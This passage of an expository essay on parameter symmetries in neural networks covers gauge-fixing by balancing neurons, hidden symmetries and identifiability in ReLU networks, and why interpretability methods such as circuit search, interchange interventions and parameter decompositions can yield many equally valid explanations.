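These results help explain why magnitude pruning works as well as it does. If training has balanced a neuron, its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length, which equals the square root of the product of the two lengths. Rescaling the neuron doesn't change that product, so comparing the lengths of two balanced neurons' outgoing weights compares two invariants. Inferring importance from size is still fallible, but it no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

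### Choosing a scale by convention

Gauge fixing balances a network by a stated rule, so we do not have to rely on training to do it. A claim about the size of the weights then has the same truth value everywhere in the orbit.

One rule, used by Terin, rescales each neuron until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. If the incoming length is n₁ and the outgoing length is n₂, multiplying the incoming weights by √(n₂/n₁) and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number makes both lengths √(n₁n₂). For h1 in the example network, n₁ is √5 and n₂ is 3, so both become about 2.59. In the rescaled network, the lengths start at about 22.4 and 0.3, and the rule again gives 2.59. For h2, both lengths are already 1. Anyone with the weights can therefore check the claim "after balancing, h1 has a larger outgoing weight than h2", which is true of both networks.

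This does not show that 2.59 is the weight's real size, because another rule gives different values. If every hidden neuron's incoming weights are scaled to length 1, as Gonon and colleagues do in one of their proofs, the outgoing weights of h1 and h2 are about 6.7 and 1. Under both rules, the sizes are determined by the same invariant, the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing lengths.

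Which neuron is larger can depend on the convention. Suppose two neurons each have an outgoing weight of 1, and their incoming weights are (3, 0) and (2, 2). Their incoming lengths are 3 and about 2.83 if length means the square root of the sum of squares, but 3 and 4 if it means the sum of absolute values. If we divide each neuron's incoming weights by their length and multiply its outgoing weight by the same number, the outgoing weight becomes equal to that length. The first neuron then has the larger outgoing weight under the first convention and the smaller under the second. A researcher who reports a size therefore has to state the whole rule, including its definition of length.

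Models of biological sequences show how a convention can also give a number a meaning. Suppose a model predicts how strongly a protein binds to a piece of DNA by summing a constant and a contribution from the letter at each position. At the first position, the contributions of A, C, G and T are 4, 3, 1 and 0. We can add 5 to all four and subtract 5 from the constant without changing any prediction, so "A contributes 4" has no content on its own. If we require the four numbers to add up to zero, they become 2, 1, −1 and −2, and each gives the effect of a letter relative to the average of all four. To study mutations from a reference sequence, we can instead set the contribution of the reference letter to zero. If that letter is A, the numbers become 0, −1, −3 and −4, and each is the predicted effect of a mutation, which a laboratory could measure.

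Terin also uses balance during training, by adding a penalty to the loss:

λ × the average over neurons of (log n₁ − log n₂)²

The penalty is zero when every neuron is balanced. Unlike weight decay, it depends only on the imbalance, not on the overall size of the weights.

The penalty in this "soft" gauge fixing changes the path of training and usually the function the network learns. As Terin notes, λ therefore differs from a gauge parameter in physics, which physicists can change without affecting any prediction.

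Small experiments confirm this. Terin trained networks with 20 hidden neurons to fit a noisy curve. With λ = 0.05, the validation error was 0.516, compared with 0.517 without the penalty, a difference well within the variation between random seeds. With λ = 0.5, the error rose to 0.63. At a step size of 0.02, training was unstable without the penalty and stable with λ = 0.2, but the stable networks had a higher error, 0.568 compared with 0.521.

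### Where no continuous rule exists

If each neuron has some non-zero incoming and outgoing weights, a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the balanced network. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero but at least one incoming weight is not, no rescaling can make its incoming and outgoing weight vectors equal in length, so balancing does not apply.

Neuron order causes a more serious problem, because a complete convention has to choose an order as well as a scale, for instance by listing neurons from largest to smallest. Saravanan and Salla prove in *No Global Gauge in Neural Weight Space* that no such convention can be continuous everywhere around a weight setting where two interchangeable neurons become identical.

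We can see why by representing two neurons as points on a sheet of paper. Suppose a rule labels one point "first" and the other "second", and we slowly rotate the points half a turn around their midpoint, so that each ends where the other began. If each label stayed with its point, the labels have now changed places. But the rule must label the same pair of positions the same way each time, so it must have switched the labels suddenly along the way. For example, a rule that puts the leftmost point first switches them when one point passes directly above the other.

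A convention can also greatly magnify small errors near the setting where the neurons coincide. Saravanan and Salla show that for conventions built from quantities that don't depend on the neurons' order, the sensitivity grows like 1/√ε, where ε measures the network's distance from that setting. Taking the square root of a number near zero magnifies errors for a similar reason. At 0.0001, the square root changes about 50 times as fast as the number under it.

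They recommend using several overlapping local conventions, as an atlas uses several maps to cover the globe. In their experiments, allowing two conventions instead of one eliminated the problem.

Wang and Wang find a related difficulty in transformers. We could start from one weight setting and move the weights at right angles to the orbit whenever the function changes, instead of fixing a rule in advance. They show that the final weights generally depend on the route the function takes. If the function changes gradually and then returns to what it was, the weights can end at a different point on the same orbit.

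These limits matter most to researchers who follow a network through training. If they sort neurons by size at every checkpoint, a different neuron may come first at the next checkpoint even though every weight has changed only slightly. A reported jump in "the weights of the largest neuron" could then come from the sorting. Matching each neuron to its counterpart at the previous checkpoint avoids this as long as no two neurons become nearly identical.

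## When different mechanisms produce the same behaviour

A claim about neurons, heads or products of weights can hold across a whole orbit. It is tempting to conclude that a network's behaviour settles such a claim, but two weight settings can compute the same function without lying in the same orbit. Here are two networks with two inputs and three hidden ReLU neurons:

Network A: y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2)

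Network B: y = ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2)

For any number z, ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). If we rewrite each neuron of A this way, we get B plus the terms x1 + x2 − (x1 + x2), which cancel, so the two networks agree on every input. Reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors can't turn A into B, because neither operation changes the side on which a neuron is active.

The claim "some neuron is active exactly when x1 is positive" is true of every network in A's orbit and false of B. We can also distinguish the two networks by deleting a neuron, even though their outputs are identical when they are intact. At the input (2, −1) both output 1, but if we delete the neuron in each that depends only on x1, A outputs −1 and B still outputs 1.

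### When behaviour settles an invariant

The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it. Every orbit lies inside a fibre, because symmetries preserve the function. If a fibre contains just one orbit, any two settings in it agree on every invariant, so the function determines all of them. If it contains two orbits, as it does for A and B, then "this setting lies in the first orbit" is an invariant claim whose truth the function does not determine. For a fixed architecture, behaviour therefore determines every invariant if and only if each fibre is a single orbit. Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry group complete when it meets this condition. A weight setting is identifiable if its fibre is a single orbit.

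The condition depends on which symmetries we count. If we counted every one-to-one rearrangement of the weight settings that preserves the function each setting computes, we would include the one that swaps A and B and leaves every other setting in place. A and B would then share an orbit, and the condition would hold trivially for every architecture. The condition is informative only if we start from symmetries that follow a general rule, such as reordering and positive rescaling in ReLU networks. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call any further redundancy a hidden symmetry.

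The example network, y = 3 ReLU(2x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2), has no hidden symmetries. Its output bends along two lines, so each of its two neurons must produce one of the bends. Reversing one or both neurons, as in the step from A to B, would leave an uncancelled linear term, such as 6x1 − 3x2.

An observer who sees only outputs can even recover the invariants. Where x2 is positive, the output is 6x1 − 2x2 on one side of the line x2 = 2x1 and equals x2 on the other. The slopes, (6, −2) and (0, 1), differ by (6, −3), whose entries are the products of the weights along the two paths through h1. So for this network, invariant facts about the weights are also behaviour-level facts.

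### Networks whose function determines their weights

The oldest results of this kind concern smooth activation functions. According to Zhao and colleagues, Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same architecture and the same weights, apart from the order and signs of their neurons. The most important condition is minimality, meaning that no network with fewer neurons computes the same function.

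According to *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, An Mei Chen, Haw-minn Lu and Robert Hecht-Nielsen worked out a nearly complete theory of the group of neuron exchanges and sign flips in 1993, though they left some room for continuous symmetries. A year later Věra Kůrková and Paul Kainen described the full symmetry group for activation functions that level off at both ends. (The theorem that a single attention layer's function determines its query-key and value-output products is a later result of the same type.)

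ReLU networks are harder to analyse because a ReLU neuron carries no information about its input while it is inactive. For almost all settings of a network with one hidden layer, reordering and rescaling are still the only symmetries. A and B are exceptions that depend on an exact balance, which a slight change to one of A's weights would generally destroy.

For deeper networks, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in 2020 how to reconstruct the weights from the places where the output bends. With two inputs, a first-layer neuron's crease is a straight line. A second-layer neuron's crease changes direction wherever it crosses a first-layer crease, because the slope of the neuron's input changes there. So where two creases cross, the one that changes direction belongs to the later layer. The method works if the creases of every pair of neurons in adjacent layers cross, and if the output's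 slope changes at every crease near these crossings.

Later theorems establish which architectures have identifiable settings. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that identifiable settings exist for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Each of these architectures has an open set of identifiable settings, so any sufficiently small change to a setting in that set gives another identifiable setting.

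Grillo and Montúfar also answer a question from *Symmetries of Neural Networks* about the dimension of the continuous sets of equivalent weights. On the open set, each hidden neuron contributes exactly one dimension, which comes from rescaling its weights. With biases, a network of the example's shape has nine parameters and two hidden neurons, so its functions form a seven-dimensional family. Shalizi guessed that the equivalent settings would consist of many copies of one continuous set, which is correct on the open set.

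The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not weight settings. The theorem guarantees that identifiable settings exist, but not that training finds them.

### How common hidden symmetries are

Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways in which hidden symmetries arise:

- A neuron may never be active, in which case small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active together, which leaves the weight between them free.
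- A later layer may flatten distinctions that earlier layers made, which removes the effect of some earlier weights.
- The activations that reach a neuron may all lie in a flat subset of the space, and the neuron's weights can then vary in directions that no input tests.

To estimate how often this happens, they drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several small architectures and measured functional dimension, the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. If a setting's functional dimension is below the maximum, it has some continuous redundancy beyond rescaling. The table gives the share of settings that reached the maximum, for networks with as many inputs as neurons per layer.

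| Layers of weights | 5 neurons per layer | 10 neurons per layer | 15 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries were therefore the norm in the deeper networks. When the researchers kept the input at five dimensions and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly instead of rising. These networks were random, not trained, and tiny by current standards. Sampling can also underestimate the dimension, and a discrete change such as the one from A to B doesn't lower it.

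Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give an exact answer for networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. For almost all settings, identifiability depends only on the signs of the second hidden layer's weights and biases. The setting fails to be identifiable in three cases:

- Some neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. It is never active, because the activations it receives are never negative.
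- Some neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always active and behaves like a linear neuron.
- Every weight from one particular first-layer neuron is positive, and all the layer's other weights and biases are negative.

In the last case, the output doesn't show where the first-layer neuron switches on. Suppose one neuron computes a = ReLU(x + 1) and the next computes ReLU(a − 3). The result is zero until x reaches 2 and then equals x − 2. Replacing the pair with a = ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(a − 4) gives the same result, but the first neuron now switches on at −2 instead of −1. A researcher who reports this threshold reports an invariant that can't be confirmed from the output.

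Gegenfurtner and colleagues use the sign test to bound the share of weight settings in a ball around zero that are identifiable. By their formula, this share is between 62% and 82% if both hidden layers have three neurons, and at least 99% if both have ten. For these architectures, they also give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two identifiable settings compute the same function.

These high shares may not carry over to deeper networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so a researcher can't establish that a network is identifiable by checking only pairs of consecutive layers.

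### Spare, split and linear neurons

We can also create equivalent networks by splitting a neuron. If we replace h1 in the example network with two copies that have the same incoming weights, (2, −1), and outgoing weights of 1.5 each, the function stays the same. To compare the two networks within one architecture, we can add a neuron with all-zero weights to the original. Both networks then have three hidden neurons, but three are active on some input in the split network and only two in the original.

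Splitting h1 into copies also changes the effect of deleting a neuron, which reordering and rescaling preserve. At the input (2, 1), deleting h1 lowers the output from 10 to 1, while deleting one of the copies lowers it only to 5.5.

In Grillo and Montúfar's formula for networks with one hidden layer, we multiply each neuron's outgoing weight by the length of its incoming weight vector, then add the results for all the neurons that share a crease. The function determines this sum, which here is 3√5 before and after the split, but not how the neurons divide it. Outgoing weights of 5 and −2 would give the same sum but raise the path norm from 10 to 22. So when a network has more neurons than it needs, the function does not determine the path norm, even though the path norm is invariant under rescaling.

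A ReLU network can be unidentifiable even when none of its neurons can be removed without changing its function, contrary to what these cases and Sussmann's result for tanh suggest. Grillo and Montúfar prove this by constructing an open set of parameter settings that have no removable neurons but still have continuous hidden symmetries. A pair of neurons that are always active causes these symmetries.

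Suppose u1 and u2 are activations from an earlier ReLU layer, so neither is ever negative. Two neurons compute ReLU(u1 + u2) and ReLU(u1 + 2u2), and each supplies one of the network's two outputs. ReLU leaves both sums unchanged, so we can replace the first neuron with ReLU(2u1 + 3u2), which is the sum of the two, and subtract the second neuron to recover the first output. The outputs stay the same, but no neuron now computes u1 + u2. Shalizi's rotation problem therefore applies to ReLU neurons that are never switched off, even though the nonlinearity removes it for ordinary ones.

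Changing a network's depth without changing its function is harder than changing its width. Grillo and Montúfar show that most architectures have an open set of parameter settings whose functions no shallower network with generic weights can compute, however wide it is. To that extent, even the number of layers can be a fact about a network's behaviour.

### Agreement on the data alone

All these results assume that two networks agree on every possible input. Researchers usually compare networks on a dataset, where many more weight changes leave the outputs the same. Zhao and colleagues use the term "data-dependent symmetry" for a weight change that preserves the outputs on particular inputs. In their extreme case of a single input, we can multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and adjust the second layer to restore the output, as long as the hidden activations are never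 all zero.

A larger dataset removes much of this freedom but not necessarily all of it. Suppose every input in the data has x1 = x2, with both positive. In the example network, h1 and h2 are then always equal, and only the sum of their outgoing weights, 3 + 1 = 4, affects the output. Changing these weights to 0 and 4 preserves every output on the data. Deleting h1 now has no effect, whereas in the original network it removed three quarters of the output. The two networks differ on inputs outside the data, such as (2, 1), where the original outputs 10 and the altered one outputs 4.

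Whether we can settle the claim "h1 matters more than h2" from behaviour therefore depends on how widely we test. Zhao and colleagues mention conditions, due to Joachim Bona-Pellissier and others, under which a ReLU network's outputs on part of the input space determine its weights up to the order and scale of its neurons. A finite dataset of similar inputs does not guarantee this.

### Many explanations of one small network

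So far the ambiguity has been about which weights a network has. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) found an ambiguity that remains even when the weights are completely known. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list every candidate explanation and test each one against the criteria interpretability researchers use.

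One common strategy is to look first for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with the rest removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

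The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for its variables inside the network. Researchers test a match with interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way and found 159 different ways, in total, to place their variables in the network that gave a perfect match. Each algorithm had at least one.

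The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

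Many of these explanations don't contradict one another. "This circuit is sufficient to compute XOR" can be true of 85 circuits at once, and the number of sufficient circuits would itself be invariant under reordering and rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network. The explanations conflict only if a researcher claims to have found *the* circuit. Méloux and colleagues do count explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and their results show that sufficiency is too weak a test to choose between such explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single one out either.

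### Any algorithm in any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the results of interchange interventions depend on which recodings of a layer's activations the researcher allows. An algorithm's variable need not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers often recode the activations before swapping them, using what the paper calls an alignment map. The map must be invertible, but the formal definition does not require it to be simple.

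There is a proof that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof has further assumptions, mainly that each layer's activations still distinguish all the inputs and that suitable activations in each layer can produce any output. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activations, store the value that the algorithm would compute for it, and turn any swapped value back into activations that lead to the required output. The map then performs the algorithm's computation itself, using the network's activations as little more than a record of the input.

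The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With a flexible nonlinear map, a simple algorithm for the task matched models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were random. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

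In another task, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to judge whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the match with two plausible algorithms deteriorated in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. Even a random network reached a match of more than 80%. The match with a third algorithm stayed at about 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

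The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Their results therefore undermine inferring a mechanism from a successful match when the researcher has placed no limit on the map, but they don't undermine interventions in general.

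Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Parameter symmetries give a partial answer, because a verdict can be the same for every network in an orbit only if the family of allowed maps is wide enough to absorb the symmetries. The linear maps in these experiments were orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection). That family is wide enough for a residual stream with RMS normalisation, where rotations are symmetries, but too narrow for a ReLU layer, where rescaling can change angles. A search there might succeed in one network and fail in an equivalent one. Allowing every invertible matrix would fix this, and the symmetries don't require nonlinear maps.

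### Whether parameter decompositions are invariant

Two methods introduced in 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition, explain a network by dividing up its weights instead of its activations. They write the full weight setting as a sum of pieces,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

and look for pieces that are simple in themselves and of which the network needs only a few on any one input. The piece of a query matrix that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a small language model came from a later method of this kind.

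Reordering, rescaling and changes of basis inside an attention head all act linearly on the weights. If g is such a symmetry and θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ, then gθ = gP₁ + gP₂ + … + gPₙ. Linearity also applies to the sum of any subset of the pieces, so a network computes the same function with the transformed subset as with the original. A decomposition that reproduces one network's outputs can therefore be transformed into one that does so for any network equivalent under these symmetries. The transformation changes the entries of each piece, but not the number of pieces, which inputs need each piece, or the effect of removing it.

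The test for simplicity may give different results for equivalent networks, depending on the method. Stochastic parameter decomposition builds each matrix from rank-one pieces, each the product of a column and a row, and multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves their rank. The attribution-based method instead penalises a measure based on the size of each piece's singular values, which rescaling changes, so it could prefer different decompositions of two equivalent networks. Both methods also search by gradient descent, so the decomposition they find may depend on scale and on the random seed even where the ideal one does not.

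Even an ideal decomposition depends on more than a network's behaviour. If we make each neuron of A and B into one piece, A needs its first piece when x1 is positive, while B needs its first piece when x1 is negative. The result is tied to one network because the pieces must add up to that network's actual weights. This requirement also rules out some of the freedom that Méloux and colleagues found, because a decomposition can't leave out most of the network. More than one decomposition may still pass.

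### Behaviour or mechanism as the target

One response is to require that a network's behaviour determine its explanation. If A and B give the same output on every possible input, the difference between them will never affect anyone who uses them. Training may produce one or the other depending on the random seed, so the difference seems to reveal nothing about the task or how to solve it. The requirement also gives us a definite standard. Once we go beyond behaviour, we have to choose which interventions and alignment maps to allow, and the results of Méloux, Sutter and their colleagues show how much can depend on that choice.

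The alternative is to allow explanations of how a particular network produces its outputs, as long as interventions can test them. Two calculators might give the same answers although one multiplies by repeated addition and the other looks products up in a table, and somebody repairing one needs to know which method it uses. Similarly, an engineer who plans to prune, edit or retrain A needs to know that deleting its first neuron will change the output at (2, −1) from 1 to −1. The corresponding prediction for B would be wrong.

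The critic of the half-swapped network replied that it was simply another network. Saying the same of the damaged network doesn't help the engineer, because A's original function doesn't determine which damaged network the deletion will produce.

The behavioural standard is also hard to apply, since nobody can run a large model on every possible input. Researchers often study mechanisms because they want to predict what a model will do on inputs they haven't tried. In the example with x1 = x2, someone who had seen only the data could not have known whether the output at (2, 1) would be 10 or 4, but could have calculated it from the weights.

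The second position seems to me better for claims about weights and neurons. A claim has empirical content if an intervention can refute it, whether or not it can be settled from the intact network's outputs. But this position depends on good tests. A researcher who says that a network implements an algorithm has to state in advance which interventions and recodings count, and should check the result on new inputs and on a network with random weights. If the random network also passes, the match is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

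Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which seem to describe different things but make the same predictions for every experiment. Deleting one neuron distinguishes A from B, so the comparison doesn't fit them, but it may fit some of the 45,000 readings of the XOR network. If two of those readings predict the same result for every intervention on the network, they differ only as descriptions, and more experiments on the network will not decide between them.
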